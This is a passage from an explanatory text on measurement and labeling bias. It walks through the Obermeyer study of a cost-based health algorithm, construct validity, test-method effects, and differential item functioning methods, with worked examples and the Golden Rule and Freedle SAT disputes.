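A score passes the last step when E[M | R = r, A = 1] = E[M | R = r, A = 2] at every score r, where M is the independent measure and E means "the average of". This resembles sufficiency, except that M replaces the result that developers trained the model to predict, so a model can pass when checked against that result but fail when checked against M.

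### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

Many American health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. The programs are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose who gets in. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. This is the best-known study of labeling bias in an algorithm, and it follows the four steps closely.

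The score was supposed to measure need for care, since the algorithm's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs. Instead, it predicted each patient's total medical costs in the coming year from the past year's insurance claims. Its makers had deliberately left race out.

Patients with the same medical need can have different healthcare costs for many reasons. Even insured patients may live far from a clinic or be unable to get time off work. Doctors may treat black patients differently, and black patients have less trust in the health system. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned black patients to a black or a white doctor. Those who saw a black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

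The researchers compared black and white patients with equal scores by counting their active chronic conditions. The hospital automatically identified patients for its program if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same scores. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Black patients could be sicker than white patients with the same score and still cost about as much because they cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions.

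Comparing selection rates would have wrongly suggested that white patients were at a disadvantage. Black patients accounted for 12 percent of the patient-years in the data (one patient-year is one patient's records for one year) but 17.7 percent of those above the cutoff. About 4.5 percent of black patient-years were above the cutoff, compared with 2.8 percent of white ones. The white rate was 0.63 times the black rate, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

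The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Label | Black share of those selected | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
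| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Using health instead of cost as the label nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were black. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to a hospital that mainly wants to save money. Such a hospital could defend the cost label, but it would have to stop saying that the score identifies the patients in greatest need.

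The study's headline figure, that the black share would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation that kept replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses from the year the algorithm was trying to predict, which no algorithm could know in advance, so the 26.7 percent is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

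Doctors, who made many of the final enrollment decisions, did little to correct the problem. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and picking those with the most predicted conditions within each band would have made it 26.9 percent.

### What has happened since 2019

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together with Obermeyer and colleagues, it tried replacing the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

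The original researchers released an artificial dataset modeled on the hospital's records, so others have kept working on the case. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converted the commercial score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions each patient would have. The prediction was almost exactly right on average, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed, but it fell short for black patients by 0.65 conditions more than for white patients.

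Only part of this gap was between similar patients. The score underpredicted illness for both black and white patients in a cluster with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and that cluster contained 49 percent of black patient-years but 33 percent of white ones. Within the cluster, a racial gap of 0.61 conditions remained. The researchers also trained two models that differed only in whether their label was cost or health. Using health reduced the overall racial gap from about 0.60 to 0.13 conditions. The cost model also overpredicted women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a large gap that the health model did not have. These figures describe artificial patients, but they suggest that a bad label can distort predictions for several groups, sometimes in different directions.

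*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a statistic intended to catch bad labels earlier, based on how easily a model learns from each group's data. Black and white high-risk patients differed clearly on this statistic when predicted total cost determined who was high-risk, but showed no detectable difference when predicted chronic conditions did.

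Despite this, cost is still used. In April, the health technology site HIT Consultant (2026) ran a promotional article recommending projected cost as "a practical proxy for clinical severity" when choosing which 5 percent of members get intensive help. The article acknowledges that documentation varies widely across populations and gives this as a reason to prefer cost.

US law now covers such tools, though it is not well suited to catching this fault. A 2024 federal rule makes hospitals and insurers assess whether their patient-care algorithms use information on race, sex, age or disability, as Fierce Healthcare reported. The rule also covers paper flowcharts and tools that determine eligibility for care, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. A court has since struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions,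 but the health department says its core protections remain in effect (HHS, 2026). The rule bans discrimination through these tools in general, but a hospital that only checked the inputs for race would have cleared the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because race wasn't among them.

### Constructs and their measurement

Jacobs and Wallach argue in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) that tools from the social sciences would have helped people catch the problem with the cost label in advance. They call a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as health need or teaching ability, a construct. Measuring a construct requires assumptions, and they trace many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature to mismatches between the construct and its measurement.

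They recommend testing reliability first, by checking whether a measurement stays the same when the quality it is meant to measure hasn't changed. A model of teacher effectiveness gave a New York teacher with 26 years of experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Few people's teaching changes that much in a year, so the model was probably measuring something else, or mostly noise.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure and is useful for its purpose. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, and the cost score does well on some and badly on others.

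| Aspect | Question | The cost score as a measure of health need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Yes, since sicker patients generally cost more |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, because cost also reflects access to care |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures already known to be valid? | It would agree with other cost-based scores, but they share its flaw |
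| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up other constructs by mistake? | Yes, it picks up differences in access that are related to race |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that played no part in building it? | Unequally, since black patients are sicker at the same score |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-established findings about the construct? | It would understate known racial gaps in health |
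| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Sicker black patients lose places to healthier white ones |

An investigator can check content validity before having any data, and for the cost score the result of that check alone is reason for concern. The answers to the questions on the list are matters of degree, so they can't establish that a measure is valid.

### How the comparison at equal scores misleads

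The most serious danger is that the independent measure used to check a score has the same flaw as the score. Suppose that at a given score, patients in group 1 really have 4 conditions and patients in group 2 have 5. Doctors have diagnosed all of group 1's conditions but only four-fifths of group 2's, because group 2 sees doctors less often. The records show 4 conditions per patient in both groups, so the score passes the check. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such a check gives a false sense of security. Their example is COMPAS, which defines reoffending as a new arrest. Its scores would probably agree with those of other models based on arrests, but that agreement would give no information about crimes the police never discovered or people they wrongly arrested.

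This objection applies to the count of chronic conditions that Obermeyer and colleagues used. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* points out that clinicians' judgment and limited resources influence recorded diagnoses. If doctors underdiagnose black patients, the true gap at equal scores is larger than one condition. The laboratory results are better evidence, since a blood test doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion and the insurance claims the algorithm used didn't include the results. But the results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests.

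*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before hospitals use it, sets three conditions for an independent measure of need. The measure must not be calculated from the model's label or from anything used to construct that label. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of how much care people use. It must also come from outside the data that feed the model. If no available measure meets all three conditions, *RISED* gives no verdict of pass or fail and treats the result as a reason to look for a better measure. Investigators of employment tests could do the same, especially where the only independent measure is a supervisor's opinion.

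Random error in the score can also look like labeling bias. Suppose a score measures illness directly but imprecisely, and 80 percent of its variation within each group reflects real differences in illness. A person's true level then tends to lie closer to the group's average than the score does. If group 2 averages one more condition than group 1, it will therefore have about 0.2 more conditions at the same score. In the hospital data, black patients averaged 1.90 active conditions and white patients 1.20, so random error could explain some of the gap at the same score. It doesn't explain why black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, or why changing only the label shrank the gap.

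Accuracy figures don't reveal a flawed label if developers calculate them with that label, as they usually do. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that extra information can make a model better at predicting its label but worse at predicting the outcome people care about. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person probably committed fewer crimes, since each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that uses the neighborhood correctly predicts more arrests for that person, but anyone who reads its output as a prediction of crime will wrongly conclude that the same person is likely to commit more crimes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues conclude that developers should leave out a feature if, with the other features held constant, it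 is related to the label in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. Applying this rule requires an assumption about the true outcome, because the data rarely include it.

### Changing the method while the ability stays the same

To look for methodological bias, an investigator changes how people take a test and leaves the ability under test alone. If one group's scores move more than the other's, the method matters. The original hiring test ran on a computer against the clock. The company could assign applicants at random, within each group, to take it with or without the clock. Suppose these are the average scores:

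| | With the clock | Without the clock | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 55 | 57 | 2 |
| Group 2 | 45 | 52 | 7 |
| Gap | 10 | 5 | |

Both groups gain, one by 7 points and the other by 2, so the gap between them narrows by 5 points. The time limit seems to account for half of the original gap.

Being sure of this takes more people than one might expect. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 and there are 50 people in each of the four cells, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 5-point difference runs from about −0.5 to 10.5, so the time limit may have affected both groups equally. With 200 people per cell, the interval is about 2 to 8. The study needs fewer people if everyone takes both versions, but practice improves the second attempt, so half of each group should start with each version.

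The result can mislead even in a large sample. If group 1 already gets nearly every question right, it has little room to gain, and the difference in gains will look like bias. The two versions may also test different abilities. Speed is part of an emergency dispatcher's job, for example, so removing the clock removes something that the test should measure. The experiment shows that the two methods give different gaps, but finding out which gap is closer to the truth takes a trusted reference or later evidence about performance.

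Medicine can sometimes check a score against a more direct measurement, but psychologists have nothing as good for reasoning skill. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and skin color affects the reading. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared these readings with direct measurements of blood drawn within minutes. Among patients with fairly safe oximeter readings of 92 to 96 percent, the blood test found a dangerously low level, under 88 percent, in 11.7 percent of black patients and 3.6 percent of white patients.

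Asking people for information can fail in a similar way. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) examines predictions of cancer risk where family history was underreported to different degrees across racial groups. An algorithm that did not use race underpredicted the risk for black participants. Adding race raised their share of the higher-risk half from 66.1 to 74.4 percent. Better questions about family history would address the cause more directly, but they would still miss relatives' cancers that were never diagnosed.

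### Penalties for wrong answers

Until 2016, the SAT gave one point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, and took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-choice question. The penalty was meant to make blind guessing worthless, and it did, because a guess among five choices gains 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0 points on average. But someone who can rule out two choices gains an average of 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/6 of a point by guessing. If two students each know 40 answers and can rule out two choices on another 20 questions, the one who guesses on those 20 has an expected score of 43.3 and the one who leaves them blank scores 40, even though they have the same knowledge.

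Critics objected that penalizing wrong answers rewards willingness to take a risk, which can differ between groups. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2014) gave men and women practice questions from SAT history tests. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty. When there was a penalty and the test was presented as an SAT, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although both groups knew the material equally well. Attitudes to risk explained less than half of the difference.

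When Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national college entrance test, the gap between men and women in skipped questions fell by 70 percent, according to Coffman and Klinowski (2020) in *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores*. Gaps in scores also narrowed, mainly among the strongest students. The SAT dropped its penalty in March 2016. Removing the penalty adds some luck to the scores, but equally for everyone who follows the advice to answer every question.

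### Examiners and instructions

Jencks found little sign that the examiner's race affects scores, but some evidence that the way the test is described does. In 1998 nobody knew how general that effect was.

In the best-known experiment on test descriptions, Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson (1995) gave Stanford students difficult verbal questions. Black students did worse than white students with similar SAT scores when the researchers described the test as a measure of ability, but the difference disappeared when they described it as a problem-solving exercise. Steele and Aronson attributed the difference to stereotype threat, the worry that a poor result will confirm a negative belief about one's group.

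Steele and Aronson adjusted their results for students' earlier SAT scores, so "no difference" meant no difference beyond the one that the SAT already showed. Sackett, Hardison and Cullen (2004) pointed out in *On Interpreting Stereotype Threat as Accounting for African American–White Differences on Cognitive Tests* that many readers had wrongly taken the experiment to mean that changing a test's description removes the whole racial gap. Later attempts to find stereotype threat have had mixed results. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018) tested more than 2,000 Dutch high school students for its effect on girls' mathematics scores and found none. Test makers should still use neutral instructions, which take little effort, but shouldn't count on them to close a gap.

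### Speech recognition and video interviews

Automated interviews can misjudge people in new ways. An applicant answers questions on camera, software turns the speech into text, and a model scores the text, sometimes along with the voice or face. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias (MLMB)* lists several possible sources of difference between groups: people may express the same trait through different behavior, software may extract features less accurately for one group, and training may give those features different weights.

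Transcription is the easiest of these to test. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The average error rate was 35 percent for black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The gap was just as large for identical short phrases spoken by both groups, so it was due to pronunciation rather than grammar or vocabulary.

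Those systems are long out of date, and newer ones do much better even on difficult speech. Zheng and colleagues report in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* that the winning entry in a 2025 competition to recognize the speech of people with speech disabilities had an error rate of 8.11 percent. Everyone in the test had a disability, so that figure doesn't show how error rates differ between groups. The winning system was also built for such speech, and an employer's interview software may have nothing comparable. An investigator needs error rates for the software the employer uses, measured on recordings of people like the employer's applicants.

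A high transcription error rate doesn't necessarily lower anyone's interview score, since the scoring model may not use the words that the software gets wrong. An investigator can check by having people carefully transcribe the same recordings and running both sets of transcripts through the model. If the correct transcripts raise group 1's average from 70 to 71 and group 2's from 62 to 68, the gap between the groups shrinks from 8 points to 3. The answers haven't changed, so transcription errors must account for the other 5 points.

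The same approach works for pictures. In 2021, journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software from the company Retorio that rated personality from video. The ratings changed when an actress put on glasses or a headscarf, and also when a bookshelf appeared in the background, although a bookshelf doesn't make a person more conscientious. This kind of test needs no data on real applicants, but testing one actress can't show how large the effect is for a whole group.

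Sometimes the problem is in how applicants receive the questions. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint in Colorado for a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at the software company Intuit through a video interview on HireVue's platform. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning, and the feedback after her rejection advised her to practice active listening. Both companies denied the allegations. A good experiment for such a case would give deaf applicants human captions for some questions and automatic captions for others. Comparing transcripts of her answers would not settle it, because an applicant who misunderstands a question gives a worse answer however well the software records it.

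Checks on video interview scores can also miss a flaw that the scores share with the ratings they are compared against. Developers often train scoring models to reproduce human interviewers' ratings, and if the interviewers marked down a foreign accent, the model will probably learn to do so too. Its scores will then agree with the interviewers' ratings in every group. A fairer comparison would have new raters judge only transcripts of the answers. But word choice can still reveal where someone comes from, and transcripts leave out clear speech, which is part of what an employer needs to measure for a telephone job.

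## Testing questions for content bias

Investigators look for content bias by testing for differential item functioning, or DIF (psychologists call a question an "item"). They compare people of equal ability from different groups, because simply comparing the groups' success rates would also pick up real differences in what people have learned.

Formally, let I be 1 if a person answers the question correctly and 0 otherwise, and let θ be the person's ability. The question has no DIF if, at every level of ability,

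P(I = 1 | θ, A = 1) = P(I = 1 | θ, A = 2)

Hutchinson and Mitchell write Scheuneman's 1979 definition as a conditional independence, I ⊥ A | θ in this notation. Nobody can observe θ, so investigators normally use the total score R instead. Many of the problems in DIF analyses arise from this substitution.

### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

Test makers often use a method that Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959 for studies of disease. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied it to test questions. It has six steps:

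1. Choose a reference group, usually the one that the test may favor, and a focal group, the one that it may harm. Sort everyone by total score, counting the question under study.
2. At each score, count how many people in the reference group got the question right (a) and wrong (b), and how many in the focal group got it right (c) and wrong (d). Let n be the number of people with that score.
3. Pool the results into one odds ratio, α = Σ(ad/n) ÷ Σ(bc/n). The odds of a right answer are the number of people who got it right divided by the number who got it wrong. If α = 1, matched people in the two groups have the same odds. If α = 2, the reference group's odds are twice as high.
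4. Convert the ratio to the scale of the Educational Testing Service (ETS): Δ = −2.35 × ln α. Zero means no DIF, and a negative value means the question is harder for the focal group.
5. Put the question in class A, B or C.
6. Send the flagged questions to reviewers, who look for a reason and decide whether it is a fault.

Camilli (2006), in *Test fairness*, gives the rules for the classes, which combine the size of the DIF with its statistical significance:

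| Class | Rule |
|---|---|
| A | Δ is not significantly different from 0, or its size is below 1 |
| B | Everything between A and C |
| C | The size of Δ is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1 |

A size of 1 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.53, and a size of 1.5 to about 1.89. Some testing programs always delete class C questions.

### One question with DIF and one without

Suppose the company gives its hiring test to 300 people from each group, and each group has 100 people with low total scores, 100 with middling scores and 100 with high scores. (A real analysis should match people on narrower bands or single scores, because people in a broad band can still differ in ability.) One of the questions uses a sailing term. Group 1 is the reference group.

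| Score band | Group 1 right (a) | Group 1 wrong (b) | Group 2 right (c) | Group 2 wrong (d) | ad/n | bc/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 14 | 9 |
| Middle | 60 | 40 | 45 | 55 | 16.5 | 9 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 70 | 30 | 12 | 7 |
| Total | 180 | 120 | 145 | 155 | 42.5 | 25 |

Overall, 60 percent of group 1 and 48 percent of group 2 get the question right. The pooled odds ratio is 42.5/25 = 1.7, so Δ = −2.35 × ln 1.7 = −1.25. The standard error of Δ is about 0.41, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2.1 to −0.4. The interval excludes zero, but the size of Δ is below 1.5, so the question belongs in class B.

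The company then tests another 600 applicants, among whom the groups are further apart. Group 1 has 50 people in the low band, 100 in the middle and 150 in the high band, and group 2 has 150, 100 and 50. These are the results for a question about percentages:

| Score band | Group 1 right (a) | Group 1 wrong (b) | Group 2 right (c) | Group 2 wrong (d) | ad/n | bc/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
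| Low | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| Middle | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| High | 120 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 160 | 140 | 27 | 27 |

The raw gap is wider this time, 67 percent against 53 percent. But within each band the two groups do equally well, with success rates of 40, 60 and 80 percent, so the ratio is 27/27 = 1 and Δ is 0. Group 2 does worse overall only because more of its members have low total scores. An investigator who compared raw success rates would have worried more about the percentage question than about the sailing question.

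ETS also measures DIF in percentage points by averaging the gaps at each score, with most weight on the scores most common in the focal group. The sailing question has a gap of 11.7 points on this measure, and the percentage question has none. Percentage points are easier to explain to a manager than Δ, and they show how little a single question matters. Dorans (2010) points out in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?* that ten questions with gaps of 10 percentage points each change the average total by only one point.

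### When the advantage depends on ability

The sailing question is harder for group 2 at every score, which psychologists call uniform DIF. With nonuniform DIF, the advantage changes with ability and may reverse. Suppose each group has 100 people in each of the low, middle and high bands. In group 1, 30, 60 and 90 people get a question right, compared with 50, 60 and 70 in group 2. Group 2 is 20 percentage points ahead in the low band and 20 behind in the high band. These differences cancel out, so the Mantel-Haenszel ratio is exactly 1.

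Logistic regression can catch this. It models the chance P of a right answer as

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

where G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The investigator fits the equation with only β₀ and β₁, then adds β₂, then β₃, and tests whether each addition improves the fit. If β₂ improves it, the question has uniform DIF. If β₃ does, the DIF is nonuniform. For the sailing question, β₂ is about −0.53, which is the natural log of the Mantel-Haenszel ratio with the sign reversed. For the question with the reversal, the log odds rise by about 1.5 per band in group 1 and by only 0.4 in group 2, so β₃ is about −1.1 per band.

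Logistic regression can also match people on several measures at once, such as separate arithmetic and vocabulary scores. Other methods, based on item response theory, estimate a curve for each group that links ability to the chance of a right answer, then compare the curves. These methods generally need larger samples.

### Bias that the total score shares

Matching people on their total score hides any bias that affects all the questions equally. Suppose a test has 50 questions worth one point each. Everyone who scored 30 has 30 right answers, whichever group they are in. So if group 2 does worse than group 1 on some questions among people with the same score, it must do better on others by the same amount, and the gaps in percentage points add up to zero. A DIF analysis can therefore never find that all the questions on a test favor the same group, even if they do.

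Suppose 25 of the 50 questions are unfairly hard for group 2, by 10 percentage points each, and the other 25 are fair. People from group 2 with a given total are then somewhat more able than people from group 1 with the same total. The analysis will show gaps of roughly 5 points against group 2 on the unfair questions, which is half the true size, and roughly 5 points in its favor on the fair ones, where it has no real advantage.

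One remedy is to remove the flagged questions from the total and run the analysis again. This works well if only a few questions are at fault. If three sailing questions each put group 2 behind by 10 points, the other 47 will favor it by only about 0.6 points each, and the three will stand out. Newer statistical methods don't need the investigator to name some fair questions in advance, but they make a similar assumption. *Analyzing Group Differences and Measurement Fairness in Process Data* (Han and Ji, 2026) looks for DIF in the steps that people take to solve a problem on a computer, to find single moves that are harder for one group. Its model assumes that most moves have no DIF. If the whole test is in doubt, the investigator needs a measure of ability from outside it.

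Random error in the total causes a different problem, because people from different groups who have the same total can still differ in average ability. Suppose group 1 averages 55 and group 2 averages 45, and 80 percent of the variation in scores within each group reflects real differences in ability. Among people who score 50, the average ability is 55 − (0.8 × 5) = 51 in group 1 and 45 + (0.8 × 5) = 49 in group 2. This 2-point difference can make a fair question look unfair to group 2. The SIBTEST method corrects for this by comparing people whose estimated abilities are equal.

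The error does no harm if the questions fit the Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, notes Holland and Thayer's finding that the Mantel-Haenszel procedure correctly shows no DIF in this case. Multiple-choice questions rarely fit the model exactly, because people with little ability get some of them right by guessing.

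### Small samples and many questions

If the company had tested a fifth as many people and got the same percentages on the sailing question, Δ would still be −1.25, but the confidence interval would run from about −3.1 to 0.6 and the question would move from class B to class A. So a class A result from a small sample doesn't mean a question is fair. A small employer should always report the confidence interval along with the class.

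False alarms are also a problem. An investigator who tests 50 fair questions at the usual 5 percent significance level should expect to flag two or three of them. Comparing three pairs of groups takes 150 tests and produces seven or eight false alarms on average. The ETS classes help because a question must also show DIF of a certain size to be flagged, but in a small sample chance alone often produces large DIF values. Testing the flagged questions again on new applicants is a better safeguard.

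Stricter tests for bias produce fewer false alarms but miss more faults. Camilli points out that a missed fault harms the test taker, while a false alarm means the test maker pays to replace a fair question. An investigator can accept some false alarms as long as reviewers examine each flagged question before anyone deletes it.

### What the reviewers have to decide

DIF alone doesn't make a question unfair. Camilli calls a question unfair only if it is relatively harder for one group and the source of the difficulty is irrelevant to what the test measures. A common source is a second skill on which people of equal overall ability differ. In a simple model,

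DIF = (weight of the second skill in the question) × (gap between the groups in that skill)

where the gap is between people who are equal in the main ability. If the weight is 1.5 and group 2 is behind by 0.4, the log odds of a right answer differ by 0.6 and Δ is −1.41. The reviewers must decide whether the second skill belongs in the test.

In a 1984 study, Camilli, Lorrie Shepard and David Williams found that the gap between black and white test takers was larger on mathematical word problems than on plain calculations. People meet most real calculations in words, so this doesn't make word problems unfair, but test makers should consider how many to include.

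Reviewers often can't explain why groups perform differently on a question. In 1951 Kenneth Eells and colleagues analyzed more than 650 questions from eight intelligence tests for differences between children of high and low social status. They attributed most of the differences to unequal familiarity with particular words, objects or processes, but could see no reasonable explanation for a substantial number of the large ones. In later studies, experts who tried to predict which questions would show DIF did little better than chance. These results are a reason to distrust explanations that reviewers think of only after seeing the numbers. It is safer to have reviewers write down their concerns about every question beforehand.

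Test makers run a separate "sensitivity review" for offensive or stereotyped material, such as a reference to a "lady lawyer", because statistical checks often don't detect such questions. Camilli recommends a diverse panel of at least 5 to 10 trained people and says that question writers shouldn't review their own work.

Test makers usually choose questions that high scorers get right and low scorers get wrong, but this can increase bias. Benjamin Wright and colleagues warned in 1976 that if richer pupils score higher in general and are also more likely to know the word "sonata", a question about sonatas will look unusually good by this standard. A test maker who keeps picking such questions will make the test more and more biased.

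### How much of a gap do bad questions explain?

Jencks presents evidence that dropping the words with the largest racial gaps from a vocabulary test hardly shrinks the overall gap. Arithmetic helps to explain why. Suppose white test takers know an average of 15 more words than black test takers on a 100-word test, a gap of 15 percentage points per word. Five of the words have gaps of 30 points. Deleting them removes 1.5 words from the gap and leaves 13.5 out of 95, or 14.2 points per word. Even if those five words are grossly unfair, they can't explain much of a gap that appears on nearly every word. Camilli similarly cites several studies in which DIF had very little effect on the distribution of total scores.

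Jencks and Phillips report that black children and slightly younger white children find the same words easy and the same words difficult. If the test used a dialect that black children didn't speak, one would expect some words to be hard for them but easy for white children of any age. They also report that the black-white score gap is, on the whole, no larger on tests of familiarity with American culture than on nonverbal tests that don't draw on a particular culture. Jencks suggests that the gap may instead reflect how children learn to deal with what they don't know, and how much emphasis they put on learning new cognitive skills.

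This evidence makes it very unlikely that a few culturally loaded questions produce most of the gap on those tests. It can't rule out a disadvantage that affects every question about equally, because that would leave the order of easy and difficult words unchanged and wouldn't give any word an unusually large gap. A nonverbal test is a partial check on this, but it wouldn't reveal a disadvantage that verbal and nonverbal tests share, such as unfamiliarity with timed tests.

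A question that has only a small effect on the average score can still decide the outcome for an individual. If the pass mark is 30 and an applicant from group 2 scores 29 after missing the sailing question, that question may be why the applicant didn't get the job.

### The Golden Rule settlement

The best-known attempt to remove unfair questions under legal pressure used raw gaps instead of DIF. In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company and several black individuals sued ETS and the Illinois insurance department over the state's exam for insurance agents. They said the exam discriminated against black candidates and had too little to do with the job. A trial court dismissed the suit twice, but an appeals court revived it, and the parties settled in November 1984, before a trial.

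Toch (1984), in *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit*, reported that the settlement required ETS to sort its questions into two pools. The preferred pool contained questions that at least 40 percent of candidates answered correctly, both overall and among black and white candidates separately, and on which the correct-answer rates of the two groups differed by less than 15 percentage points. ETS had to build new tests from this pool as long as it held enough questions, and to publish results by race. The agreement lasted seven years, and ETS admitted no guilt. Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989), in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*, add that questions with the smallest racial difference generally had priority within each content area.

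Both of the hiring company's questions would enter the preferred pool, with gaps of 11.7 points for the sailing question and 13.3 for the percentage question. If they came from the same content area, the sailing question would have priority, although it is the only one with DIF. Suppose the groups were a little further apart, with 30, 100 and 170 people from group 1 in the three bands and the reverse for group 2. The percentage question would then have a gap of 18.7 points and fall out of the preferred pool, even though it would still be equally hard for equally able people.

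Martin Shapiro, a psychologist who advised Golden Rule, defended the rule by arguing that if two questions cover the same content and are equally difficult, there is no plausible reason to use the one with the larger racial difference. This assumes that the two questions measure the skill equally well, which may be false. On another question about percentages, 55, 60 and 65 percent of people in the low, middle and high bands might answer correctly, whatever their group. Among the second set of applicants, 60 percent would get it right overall, the same as for the original question. Its racial gap would be only 3.3 points instead of 13.3, because it barely distinguishes strong applicants from weak ones. A company that always chose the question with the smaller gap would gradually fill its test with questions of this kind.

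ETS's lawyer, Stanford von Mayrhauser, rightly called it an "unwarranted inferential leap" to conclude that a test is biased because groups perform differently on it. But he also said that the overwhelming majority of the exam's questions already met the new standard. If so, the settlement couldn't have harmed the exam or helped black candidates much. Five years later, Shapiro and colleagues, who were Golden Rule's consultant and lawyers, wrote that there was significant evidence the settlement "worked", by which they meant that it reduced racial differences in the results. A smaller gap could come from removing unfair questions or from adding uninformative ones. Still, the parties negotiated before Holland and Thayer had brought the Mantel-Haenszel method to testing, and Shapiro and colleagues could fairly complain that psychologists' existing methods hadn't reduced the gaps.

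Results were still being published long after the agreement ended. Pearson's *2025 Candidate Performance Report* (2026), prepared for the Illinois insurance department, gives pass rates by ethnicity on the life insurance exam from 1985 to 2025, and results for individual questions. Racial gaps in such exams have also persisted. On the settlement's 25th anniversary, an interest group, the Coalition for Financial Security, said it had found "double-digit racial disparities" in pass rates for state life insurance exams, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Group Criticizes Agent Licensing Programs* (2009). That figure doesn't show whether any questions were unfair.

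### The dispute over easy and hard SAT questions

In *Correcting the SAT's Ethnic and Social-Class Bias* (2003), Roy Freedle, an ETS researcher, found that among students with equal scores on the verbal part of the SAT, white students did better on many of the easy questions and black students on many of the hard ones. Checks of single questions could miss this pattern. Freedle thought that easy questions use everyday words, which white students pick up from the people around them, while students of all groups are more likely to learn the rarer words in hard questions by studying. He proposed an additional score based only on the harder half of the verbal questions.

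Neil Dorans, also of ETS, replied in 2004 that Freedle had calculated success rates incorrectly. At each score level, Freedle divided the number of right answers by the number of people who attempted the question, not by everyone who took the test. Suppose two groups of 100 each have 40 right answers on a late question. Everyone in one group attempts it, but only half of the other group does. Freedle's method gives success rates of 40 percent and 80 percent, even though the groups did equally well. When Dorans counted everybody, the large differences on the hard half shrank greatly. Dorans and Zeller also ran their own DIF analyses in *Examining Freedle's Claims About Bias and His Proposed Solution* (2004), and the results were inconsistent with Freedle's analyses of old SAT editions. Freedle defended his work in *The Truth and the Truthful Sages That Spin It* (2004).

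Dorans also objected to the proposed score, noting that groups differ less on very hard questions partly because almost everyone does badly on them. He compared this to setting a high-jump bar at eight feet, which nobody in a school could clear. The gap between the school's high jumpers and everyone else would vanish, but so would any information about how high anyone can jump. For black students, a score from the harder half had a reliability of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for the easier half.

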